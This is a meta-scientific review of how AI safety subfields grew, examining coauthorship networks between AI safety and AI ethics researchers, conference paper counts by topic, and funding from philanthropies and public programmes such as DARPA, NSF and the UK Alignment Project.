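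The foundation also pays for training. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) reports that the foundation selected 16 people from 150 applications in its first PhD fellowship round. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, which it describes as a 35% increase in applications. The increase from Tilli's figure is 60%, so the foundation must have counted first-round applications differently in the two reports. Three of the 14 new fellows have supervisors who had received grants from the foundation, an early sign that researchers in this field are training successors.

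More applications do not necessarily mean a larger field, since fellowships also attract people who need funding. Attendance at the Cooperative AI Foundation's annual summer school is no better a measure, because the organisers decide how many people to admit. The number of attendees fell from over 65 in 2025 (the foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*) to 45 in 2026 (its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*).

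A stronger sign is that other funders have joined. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a joint fund for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents. ARIA is a British government research agency. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) calls this "a new area of research", although Google DeepMind staff had helped write the 2020 agenda, which reviewed decades of related work. The subject may look new because language-model agents are new.

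### Citation clusters before language models took over

An earlier study of AI safety research by Toner and Acharya shows where interpretability stood before most of this growth. They looked for citation clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained keywords such as "adversarial example" or "inverse reinforcement learning", and found 42. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then checked random samples of abstracts and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of papers seemed relevant. Those eight contained 15,197 papers.

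| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant | Most-cited work | Leading regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Papers from 2014 and 2015 on fooling deep networks | US ahead, China growing fast |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Zeiler and Fergus, 2014 | US ahead, EU close behind, China well behind |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% | A 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations | US ahead, then the EU, then China |

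In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of being given a fixed objective. Most papers in the reward learning clusters came from robotics, and much of the work aimed to make robots respond better to their users, not to prevent serious harm. The relevance estimates are also uncertain, since Toner and Acharya rate one cluster on learning from human feedback as 81% relevant in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

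One proposed explanation for the EU's strength in interpretability is its 2016 privacy law, the GDPR, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. This is plausible, but interpretability also grew outside the EU, which shows that researchers had other reasons too. A better test would compare the change in the EU's interpretability output after 2016 with the change in its output in other areas of machine learning.

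Toner and Acharya's method of choosing clusters also left out the language half of interpretability's history. They rejected a cluster of 548 NLP papers because only about 16% seemed relevant, though they found this case especially unclear. Some of those papers studied how networks represent language, the subject of the BlackboxNLP community. This work fell into a separate citation cluster, which supports Barez and colleagues' account that vision and language researchers pursued similar questions separately.

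More recent data do not break the comparison down by topic, so they cannot show whether Europe is still relatively strong in interpretability. For 2017 to 2022, ETO found European authors on 19% of AI safety articles and Chinese authors on 12%. Among highly cited articles, the shares were 15% for European authors and 20% for Chinese authors.

### The largest and smallest topics in 2026

The conference tracker, which used a language model to label papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, divides safety research by topic. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 of 2,328 papers (28%). Training methods for alignment, which aim to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, come second with 457, followed by adversarial robustness with 298 and red-teaming with 286.

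Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. That date is less certain than interpretability's lead in 2026, because the tracker found only 101 safety papers in all of 2023. Interpretability might also have taken the lead later if the tracker had combined robustness with red-teaming, since both involve attacking models. Together they have 584 papers, only 73 fewer than interpretability. But other choices make interpretability look smaller, because the tracker leaves out ACL, where many NLP interpretability researchers publish, and puts general work on explaining models in a class outside safety.

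The current size of cooperative AI is unknown because it has no category of its own. The closest category, multi-agent safety, has 45 papers, but some of these concern agents that collude or attack one another, and much work on cooperation, such as a theorem about bargaining, would not count as safety.

Several topics hardly appear. The tracker includes nine papers on control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, and five on model organisms, models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it. There are three on biological risk and two on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

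The low paper counts for control and model organisms may understate how many people work on these topics. A conference count in 2022 would have missed most of the mechanistic interpretability community, which was then publishing on blogs and forums, and researchers in control and model organisms may be doing the same now. The tracker also gives each paper only one topic, so some of their papers may be counted under other topics. For example, a paper on catching a model that disobeys could count as control or as monitoring, which has 53 papers.

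Biological risk and AI welfare probably have a different explanation. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might be counted under dangerous-capability evaluations, which has 55 papers, and researchers may withhold details that could help an attacker. Work on AI welfare is often philosophical and would suit a philosophy journal better than a machine-learning conference. Both fields may still be small, but finding out would require counting reports, preprints, and papers in biosecurity and philosophy journals.

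### Three routes compared

| | Security and machine learning | Interpretability | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent disciplines | Computer security and machine learning | Machine learning, mainly computer vision, and NLP | Game theory and multi-agent research, with several others |
| Founding texts | Papers on spam filters (2004) and on fooling neural networks (2013 and 2014) | Zeiler and Fergus (2014) and the circuits articles (2020–2021) | Dafoe and colleagues (2020) |
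| First dedicated money | No founding grant known | Unclear; a small related prize in 2017, then company teams and charities | $15 million, announced in 2021 |
| First regular venue | AISec workshop, from 2008 | BlackboxNLP workshop, from 2018 | A NeurIPS workshop in 2020, then an annual summer school |
| Papers in the tracker | 298 on robustness and 286 on red-teaming | 657 | Unknown; 45 on multi-agent safety |
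| Treatment of earlier work | Newcomers rediscovered much of it | Newcomers rediscovered much of it | The founding text reviewed it |

In all three subfields, people had worked on the problem for years before the field took its present form. Each had an early workshop at an established conference, where researchers could take part without leaving their own discipline. Each changed direction when language models became the main object of study, which brought in people who did not know the older work.

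The role of money varied most. Security researchers had a workshop and a taxonomy of attacks without a known founding donor. Interpretability depended heavily on a few companies, whereas a single donation paid for most of cooperative AI's early institutions. These cases suggest that a subfield can begin without a large donation. Money may matter more for how quickly the subfield gains students, positions and meetings.

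People from different disciplines also came together in different ways. Security and machine-learning researchers had a practical problem that neither group could solve alone. The two interpretability communities worked separately for several years and could have continued to do so. The founders of cooperative AI tried to bring economists and machine-learning researchers together, and six years later it is still too early to say whether the two groups will keep working together without the foundation's support.

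Researchers tend to study fields that grew, so this comparison, like Bettencourt and Kaiser's, leaves out groups that failed. A fairer comparison would start with every new workshop at NeurIPS in, say, 2018 to 2020, record which had an agenda, a funder or members from several disciplines, and then check which workshops still had an active community five years later.

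## Who connects separate research communities

Two research communities can work on similar problems for years with few people belonging to both. Researchers can use coauthorship networks to measure how separate the communities are and to find the people who connect them. One recent study used these networks to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, and another used them to examine who connects researchers within AI safety.

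### Measuring separation against chance

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. In the earlier network of six authors, Ana and Ben came from security, Dev and Emma from machine learning, and Chloe had training in both. Four of the six links involve Chloe. If a study leaves her out, only the Ana–Ben and Dev–Emma links remain, and homophily is 100%. If it includes her but counts none of her links as same-group, homophily is 33%. If it assigns her to security, homophily is 67%.

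Laber and Klein (2026), in *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily*, use a stricter definition of homophily, under which links between similar people must be more common than chance would produce. The share of links within groups can't show this by itself. If 80% of authors belonged to one group and 20% to another, and everyone chose coauthors at random, 68% of links would still join members of the same group.

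Studies therefore compare the real network with null models. One kind keeps every link in place and reassigns the group labels at random. With Chloe left out, Ana and Ben get the same label in one shuffle out of three, which gives 100% homophily, as in the real network. So six authors are far too few to show that security researchers prefer one another.

The other kind keeps each author's number of links but changes whom they link to. It might replace Ana–Ben and Dev–Emma with Ana–Dev and Ben–Emma. Homophily, measured without Chloe, then falls from 100% to 0%, but her betweenness is still 4. She is central because she has four links, whatever the other authors' disciplines.

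Counting pairs can also give a few large papers too much influence. Suppose ten safety researchers write one paper together, which creates 45 links. Fifteen other papers each have two safety authors and one ethics author, and nobody appears on two papers. Fifteen of the 16 papers have authors from both fields, but 60 of the 90 links join people from the same field, so homophily is 67%. Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg (2021), in *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily*, found gender patterns in scientific collaboration that pair-based measures could not fully capture. They propose measuring whole groups instead, but also show that some natural definitions of group homophily are mathematically impossible to satisfy.

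### AI safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025) conducted the largest study of this divide, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by the labels of their papers. For the author network, they kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

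| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) | 6,442 |
| Authors of one paper | 8,401 (52%) | 6,261 (39%) | 1,464 (9%) | 16,126 |
| Authors of two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) | 4,564 |

They report a homophily of 83.1%, which they describe as the starkest evidence of a schism. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are almost exactly consistent with a calculation that included only three kinds of link. Out of every 100 links, about 47 would join two safety researchers, 36 would join two ethics researchers, and 17 would join one of each. But half of the repeat authors are mixed, and it is unclear what happened to their links.

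If Roytburg and Miller left out mixed authors, the figure describes a minority of the network. With random linking, only about 24% of all links would join two non-mixed authors. As Chloe's case shows, leaving out people who work in both fields can make the fields look much more separate than they are.

The 17 cross-group links also could not exist under the paper's rule for labelling authors. Two authors are linked if they wrote a paper together, and that paper counts towards both their labels, so anyone who has coauthored a safety paper cannot be an ethics-only author. The calculation must therefore have used a looser rule, perhaps one that put each author on the side where most of their keywords fell. The published code should show which rule was used.

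A looser rule would still exaggerate homophily, because coauthors share at least one paper and so tend to get the same label. Suppose every author has three papers, each pair of coauthors shares one of them, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If authors take the label that most of their papers have, 62.5% of coauthor pairs will have matching labels, compared with 50% if the authors' labels are shuffled. A better null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

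The study's second network avoids this problem because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper only by its own text. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with about 52% by chance, given how many links each side has. This is better evidence that the separation is real, but the two sides still have a good deal of contact. With mixed papers left out, about 37% of safety papers' links lead to ethics papers, compared with about 60% by chance.

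Prolific authors strongly influence this result, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links. The keywords may also split one person's work between fields. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers on explaining models could be assigned to different fields.

### Distances between the two fields

The next table gives the share of author pairs whose shortest path is no longer than a certain number of steps.

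| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of cross-group pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the group labels were shuffled. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be that close, so part of the distance between the groups comes from how loosely connected ethics research is, at least at these conferences.

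The 21.5% baseline is also too high, because pairs within the same field average only 19.3%. The shuffle probably gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors too, who tend to have more papers and therefore more coauthors. If it had moved labels only among safety-only and ethics-only authors, the expected share would be the average for all pairs of such authors, about 18.6%, and the gap would be less than 2 percentage points instead of nearly 5. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-field average is no longer statistically significant.

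Long co-authorship distances are normal even within a single field. Lee and colleagues found an average of about seven links between network scientists, and *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network* (2019) reports an average of 6.8 in a larger connected component of 32,904 scientists. A distance of six or seven links between two researchers is therefore not evidence of a divide, whether both work on safety or one works on ethics.

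### How fragile the bridges are

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics research. The 1% of authors with the most links lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, that share fell to zero.

| Authors removed | Top 1%: real network | Top 1%: shuffled labels | Top 1%: rewired links | Top 5%: real network | Top 5%: shuffled labels | Top 5%: rewired links |
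|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the concentration is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the same people still carry 52.9% of the paths between the two resulting groups of authors. Rewiring the coauthorship network gives 38.3%, the share expected just because some people have many more coauthors than others. Clustering among real researchers adds about 15 points to that, and the divide between safety and ethics adds about 5 more.

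Concentration like this is common in science. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* studied a database of physics preprints from 1995 to 1999. On average, 64% of the shortest paths from other scientists to a given scientist passed through just one of that person's collaborators, and another 17% passed through a second. Of the roughly 44,000 scientists in the main component, about 31,000 were connected to Newman through just two of his collaborators. *Two Decades of Network Science* found a strong correlation between authors' citations and their betweenness, a measure of how often they lie on the shortest paths between others.

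The fall to zero appears to result from the test's design. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removed all of them, leaving none to carry any paths. The share also falls to exactly zero in both null models. If the study had picked a new top 1% after each removal, that group's share could hardly be zero while the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths.

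Removing 50 authors should have removed all 46 in the top 1%, but 13.2% of the paths still went through that group. The study may have used slightly different rankings to choose the top 1% and to decide whom to remove, which would have left a few of the 46 in the network after the first 50 removals.

Many paths between safety and ethics remained without these authors, and most of them went through other well-connected people. In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc misread the zero to mean that the two fields would be completely disconnected without them.

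In Roytburg and Miller's figures for the top 5%, that group's share had fallen after 200 removals by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. These figures contradict their statement that the decline "far outpaces the decay in our null models". In the abstract of their December 2025 preprint, they also claimed that cross-field collaboration depends on "a handful of critical brokers". The abstract published in July 2026 omits that sentence, but they still describe the connection as extremely fragile in the published article.

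Another of their results supports a weaker version of the claim. When they removed the 400 authors with the most links, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so cross-group links fell from 16.9% to 9.3% of the links counted. Well-connected authors seem to have more than their share of these links, but the result doesn't show what losing only a handful of them would do. A direct test of fragility would count how many safety–ethics pairs could still reach each other after each removal, and compare them with pairs inside each field.

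### Brokers within AI safety

In 2026, social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped an author network from 200 AI safety papers published from 2015 to 2025. It included 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors were in one connected component. In the sciences Newman studied, the largest component usually held 80–90% of authors, so AI safety looks at least as connected as those fields.

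Fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60% of authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career, and relatively few were graduate students who had left for industry or a non-profit. This suggests that people who change employers connect universities, companies and non-profits because they keep old coauthors and gain new ones.

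The two percentages can both be true only if many authors tie at the same betweenness score, so that far fewer than a quarter are above the 75th percentile. Without ties, about 454 of the 1,815 authors would be above it, and 60% of those would be 272 people, or 15% of all authors. Ties are very likely because anyone with a single paper has a betweenness of zero. That person's coauthors are all directly linked to one another, so no shortest path needs to go through that person.

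The finding about affiliations is weaker because both measures depend on how many papers an author has. An author needs at least two papers to have a betweenness above zero, and usually needs two to show a change of employer. Authors with one paper therefore have zero betweenness and usually one affiliation, which would make people with several affiliations look like brokers even if moving made no difference. A fairer comparison would check whether, among authors with the same number of papers, those who had moved scored higher than those who had stayed.

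### How the choice of papers affects the network

The students assembled the 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the field's canon. They started from landmark papers, looked through X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Google Scholar pages of prominent researchers, and checked the result against four expert reading lists.

One reader, asked for feedback, said that 200 papers was very few. Adding the papers that fellowship programmes list on their websites would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. Many of these programmes use mentors from universities, which might help explain why universities looked so central. Another reader pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200, and that choosing a canon from a few reading lists affects the conclusions.

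The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinion. They had considered measurable criteria but worried that keywords would misrepresent a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. They agreed that it was important to check the results against a larger, less selective set of papers, and planned to do so. They also accepted that fellows might list their graduate programme as their employer, which would credit universities with work done elsewhere.

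The critics are right, particularly about the size of the largest component. If a study finds papers by looking up prominent researchers, each paper it adds for someone already in the network is automatically connected to the rest. The hand-picked papers may therefore reflect who is well known more than how connected the whole field is. The finding that different kinds of institution are linked is less vulnerable to this criticism, because the students could find well-known authors without choosing papers by affiliation. Institutions linked to their own kind only slightly more often than to others, with a score of 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means complete separation. The students compare the field to a trading zone between institutions from different sectors.

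### How much a shared paper counts

The students also had to decide how strong a link each paper creates, since people on a long author list may hardly have worked together. Newman gave every pair on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1), as if each author divided their time equally among the others. If two people write three papers together, with four, two and three authors, their link has a total weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6.

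The students describe their weights as Newman's but give the formula 1/√(n − 1). On a ten-author paper, this gives each pair of coauthors a weight of 1/3, three times Newman's 1/9.

| Authors on the paper | Weight per pair, Newman | Total per author, Newman | Weight per pair, students | Total per author, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
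| 101 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Newman's formula gives an author a total weight of 1 from any joint paper. Under the students' formula, one paper with 100 coauthors counts as much as ten papers with one coauthor each. The square root still reduces the influence of long author lists, but much less than Newman's formula does, which matters in a field whose landmark papers often have dozens of authors.

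The choice of weights can also change who counts as a broker. Newman treats the distance between two coauthors as 1 divided by the weight of their link. If two people's only joint paper has ten authors, they are 9 apart with Newman's weights and 3 apart with the students'. Suppose they are also connected through a chain of three other people, and each neighbouring pair in the chain has written one two-author paper. That route has a length of 4, so with Newman's weights it is the shortest path and the three people are brokers. With the students' weights, the direct link is shorter. This could affect the students' betweenness scores if they used the weights to measure distance.

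### What safety and ethics papers write about each other

Researchers can respond to another field's arguments without writing a paper with its members. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such responses in 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. A language model read the 3,536 papers with available full text and scored each from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined ideas from both. Scores of 3 and above counted as high.

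| Mode | Engages directly | Combines ideas | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers, 95.4% did not engage with the other field, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers did not even mention it. Among the papers that did engage, ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, for example by arguing that attention to future existential threats hides harm that AI already causes. Safety papers more often put ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing what ethics researchers argue.

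The label "disengagement" makes the result sound more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a paper also gets this label if it has no reason to mention them. A study of one circuit in a language model, for example, might not need to discuss fairness. The result would be more informative with a comparison, such as how often computer vision papers discuss language researchers' arguments.

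The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only modestly with the model's (κ = 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas). They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62, so the final agreement is not an independent check. But even if the model had missed as many engaged papers as it found, over 90% of papers would still be disengaged.

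Values are the main common ground in the 59 bridging papers. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. For instance, researchers might use a safety technique for training models on human preferences to study whose preferences a model should learn. None of the bridging papers deals with methods for resisting attacks, although a fifth of disengaged papers do. The security and machine-learning researchers who began working together on adversarial inputs have apparently not brought AI ethics into that work.

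### Connecting problems without merging communities

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics to become one discipline. They argue that each gives policymakers an incomplete picture, because safety reports neglect bias, while ethics frameworks neglect catastrophic risks. They propose tests that require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly at the same time. They also want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. These tracks would certainly increase the number of cross-group links, but the links would not show that the coauthors had a problem worth working on together.

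Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a narrower case. They argue only for connecting problems, which they distinguish from connecting communities or worldviews. Their best example is how safeguards interact. Some methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups, and making a model both robust and private is provably harder than doing either alone. A safety team and an ethics team could each meet its own standards and still cause harm that neither was looking for.

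They also find that both fields criticise how people evaluate AI systems. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may be detecting something else, such as the word "not". A shared account of what tests can show would help both fields, even if they disagree about which risks matter most.

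This evidence shows that the problems overlap, but not that joint work would solve them better. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare the results of the 59 bridging papers with those of similar papers from one field. The history of adversarial machine learning gives some support for joint work, since researchers built a defence that failed against essentially the same attack an earlier group had described. But they might have avoided that mistake just by reading the earlier group's papers.

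Merging the communities could have drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate groups can pursue independent lines of research, and that a forced synthesis might weaken both. The groups also have different priorities and funding sources. Some of their disagreements are about values, so more contact may clarify them without resolving them. Confrontation can also be useful because it makes researchers explain whose evidence they trust and why. For example, some ethics researchers argue that work on extreme risks takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. A joint research programme that avoided this argument would hide a choice about how to divide limited resources.

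Researchers seem to want contact between their communities more than they want to unify them. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area, which is consistent with the large share of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data. But technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than researchers in governance or in sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it. The survey probably understates the separation, because it recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose purpose is to bring these groups together.

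Some interviewees valued that conference but thought its attempts to connect the fields were superficial, and one said they "didn't quite work this year". The same interviewee thought people should acknowledge other perspectives without expecting the fields to give up their differences. Bo and colleagues warn that unification from above could narrow the range of accepted methods and let some academics decide whose work counts.

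The interviews also show why few people become brokers. An academic who works on normative questions found it hard to connect experts in human-centred AI with people interested in the subject. A student in theoretical AI struggled to establish credibility in both that field and human–computer interaction because the two fields have incompatible publication norms. Another student planned to fit social questions into a PhD that would still look like ordinary AI research to their adviser. A coauthorship network would record such a person as a technical researcher until they published with someone from the other field.

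## Who pays for AI safety research and what the money starts

Researchers who want to work between two fields need funding, and its source can be hard to trace. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on making learning systems safe. Its partners were the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a large funder (now called Coefficient Giving, according to its grantee GiveWell). According to the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the partners planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for this programme, which NSF would pass on to research projects, so adding up both funders' grants would count that $5 million twice.

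### Three incomplete records

Grant databases are the best starting point for estimating total funding because they list recipients and amounts, but the total depends on which grants count as AI safety. NSF and its partners put $140 million into seven AI institutes whose work includes ethical and trustworthy AI. Adding the institutes to the safe-learning programme raises the total from $20 million to $160 million.

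Name changes also make funding harder to trace. A search for Coefficient Giving can miss grants it made as Open Philanthropy. NSF says on its October 2026 web page *Super Intelligence* that it is adopting that term in its communications because of a presidential order, so a search for "artificial intelligence" may soon miss some of its programmes.

Acknowledgements seldom give amounts, so a $5,000 travel grant and a $2 million laboratory grant may each get one line. They also omit money that doesn't lead to papers. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* quotes an estimate from LessWrong that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, or 12% of all its giving. The conference tracker found 120 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS whose authors credit Open Philanthropy. That works out to $2.8 million per paper, far more than a conference paper costs, so most of the money must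 have gone to other things, such as training, policy work, or research published elsewhere.

Company spending is the hardest to trace because it consists mainly of salaries and computing. Companies don't list these as grants, and employees rarely mention their salaries in a paper's acknowledgments. The tracker found Google DeepMind authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. An outsider could estimate salaries by multiplying the number of safety staff by a typical salary, but would have to guess the cost of computing. Some of the work, such as making a model follow instructions better, can also be both safety research and product development.

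### What the acknowledgements show

The tracker looked for funders and employers by searching the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an employer, a funder or only a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full text had a verified link to an organisation or funder on the list.

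Open Philanthropy has 120 funding credits in these papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, has 10, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has 8. Even so, Open Philanthropy's credits appear in only about 5% of all the safety papers.

The share of papers with any link has fallen.

| | 2019 | 2019–2025 | 2026 |
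|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with full text | 9 | about 1,350 | 954 |
| Papers with a verified link | 5 | about 450 | 150 |
| Share with a link | 56% | about 33% | 16% |

The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, too few to show much on their own. The middle column, calculated by subtracting 2026 from the overall totals, is more useful. If the tracker defined a link the same way throughout, the 2026 share was about half the average for the earlier years. Papers with a link to a listed organisation still rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while papers without one rose from 4 to 804.

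All these shares are lower bounds. The tracker could find only organisations on its list and searched only the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. Its creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to between 17% and 18%. The 2026 share would match the earlier average only if the tracker had missed more than half of that year's links, which seems unlikely unless its list leaves out many new organisations.

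The fall is therefore probably real at these three conferences, but it may not hold for the whole field, because dedicated safety organisations publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. The list also includes general AI companies and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, so a link does not always mean a dedicated safety organisation was involved. A paper whose authors thank only a public agency such as NSF would probably count as having no link.

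### Public programmes

In 2018 NSF announced a five-year award for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, the largest item in a $78.2 million portfolio of more than 225 cybersecurity projects. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led the center. UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists Dan Boneh, a cryptographer, and Percy Liang, a machine-learning researcher, among the members. McDaniel and two other members, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Somesh Jha, later contributed to the 2021 US–German research agenda. McDaniel and colleagues argued there that funding could speed up the formal verification of models because researchers were already interested in it.

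DARPA, the US military's research agency, created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against attacks that their designers had specified in advance (DARPA, 2019). One team, at the University of Maryland, received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. The programme also produced shared tools, including a testbed for defences, a software toolbox and a set of images for testing printed patches that hide objects from a vision system, according to DARPA's *GARD*. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. The Pentagon was then passing some of GARD's tools to the office that spreads AI through the military, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). In March 2025, Bastian's *Securing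 Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* presented a later DARPA programme on AI security to possible applicants.

DARPA was also paying for work close to interpretability. Its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 for a programme on explainable AI. That was far more than the Distill Prize, and it is a good candidate for interpretability's first substantial public money. But the programme's purpose was to give military users explanations they could understand and trust, not to work out a network's circuits. The same budget paid for Assured Autonomy, a programme on proving that vehicles and other machines with learned components stay safe in uncertain surroundings.

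In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the institute then announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. It is less clear how much of this has reached researchers. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government announced 60 grants, with a second round to follow, and said the £27 million "will now be made available". On the fund's website, the institute describes over £27 million as already awarded in the first round. If that is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the second round will need new money.

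The Alignment Project is also only partly funded by governments. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the other supporters. Governments could have given at most £21.4 million.

The newest American programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which the agencies plan to review every six months. By August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Each project may receive $750,000 to $3 million, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a blog post from a company that helps people apply for grants. The figure below for British grants on the wider social effects of AI comes from another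 of the company's posts, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

| Programme | Period | Published sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, US | Fiscal 2018–2020 | $62.3 million, including the 2020 request | DARPA |
| Assured Autonomy, US | Fiscal 2018–2020 | $58.8 million, including the 2020 request | DARPA |
| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, US | From 2018 | $10 million over five years | NSF |
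| GARD, US | 2019 to fiscal 2024 | No total; $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 | DefenseScoop |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US | Fiscal 2023–2024 | $20 million planned | NSF |
| Alignment Project, UK | From July 2025 | £27 million, partly private | UK AI Security Institute |
| Systemic safety grants, UK | By March 2026 | About £4 million | Cummings |
| AI Forge, US | From June 2026 | No total yet | GovSignals |

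These sums are small compared with general spending on AI. NSF alone now invests over $700 million a year in AI, and the safe-learning programme's $10 million a year would be about 1.4% of that.

Funders also influence which researchers work together. The 2023 safe-learning call explicitly excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a joint project between a safety group and a security group would have had to leave out the security group's main subject. AI Forge covers both adversarial robustness and AI control, which gives such groups a reason to apply together.

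### Whether the money came first

Funding can start a topic that nobody could otherwise afford to study, enlarge a topic that already has researchers, or draw researchers from nearby work. Publication dates help distinguish these roles. Funding may have started a topic if the first papers appeared only after the first grant, but it can only have enlarged the topic if the papers came first.

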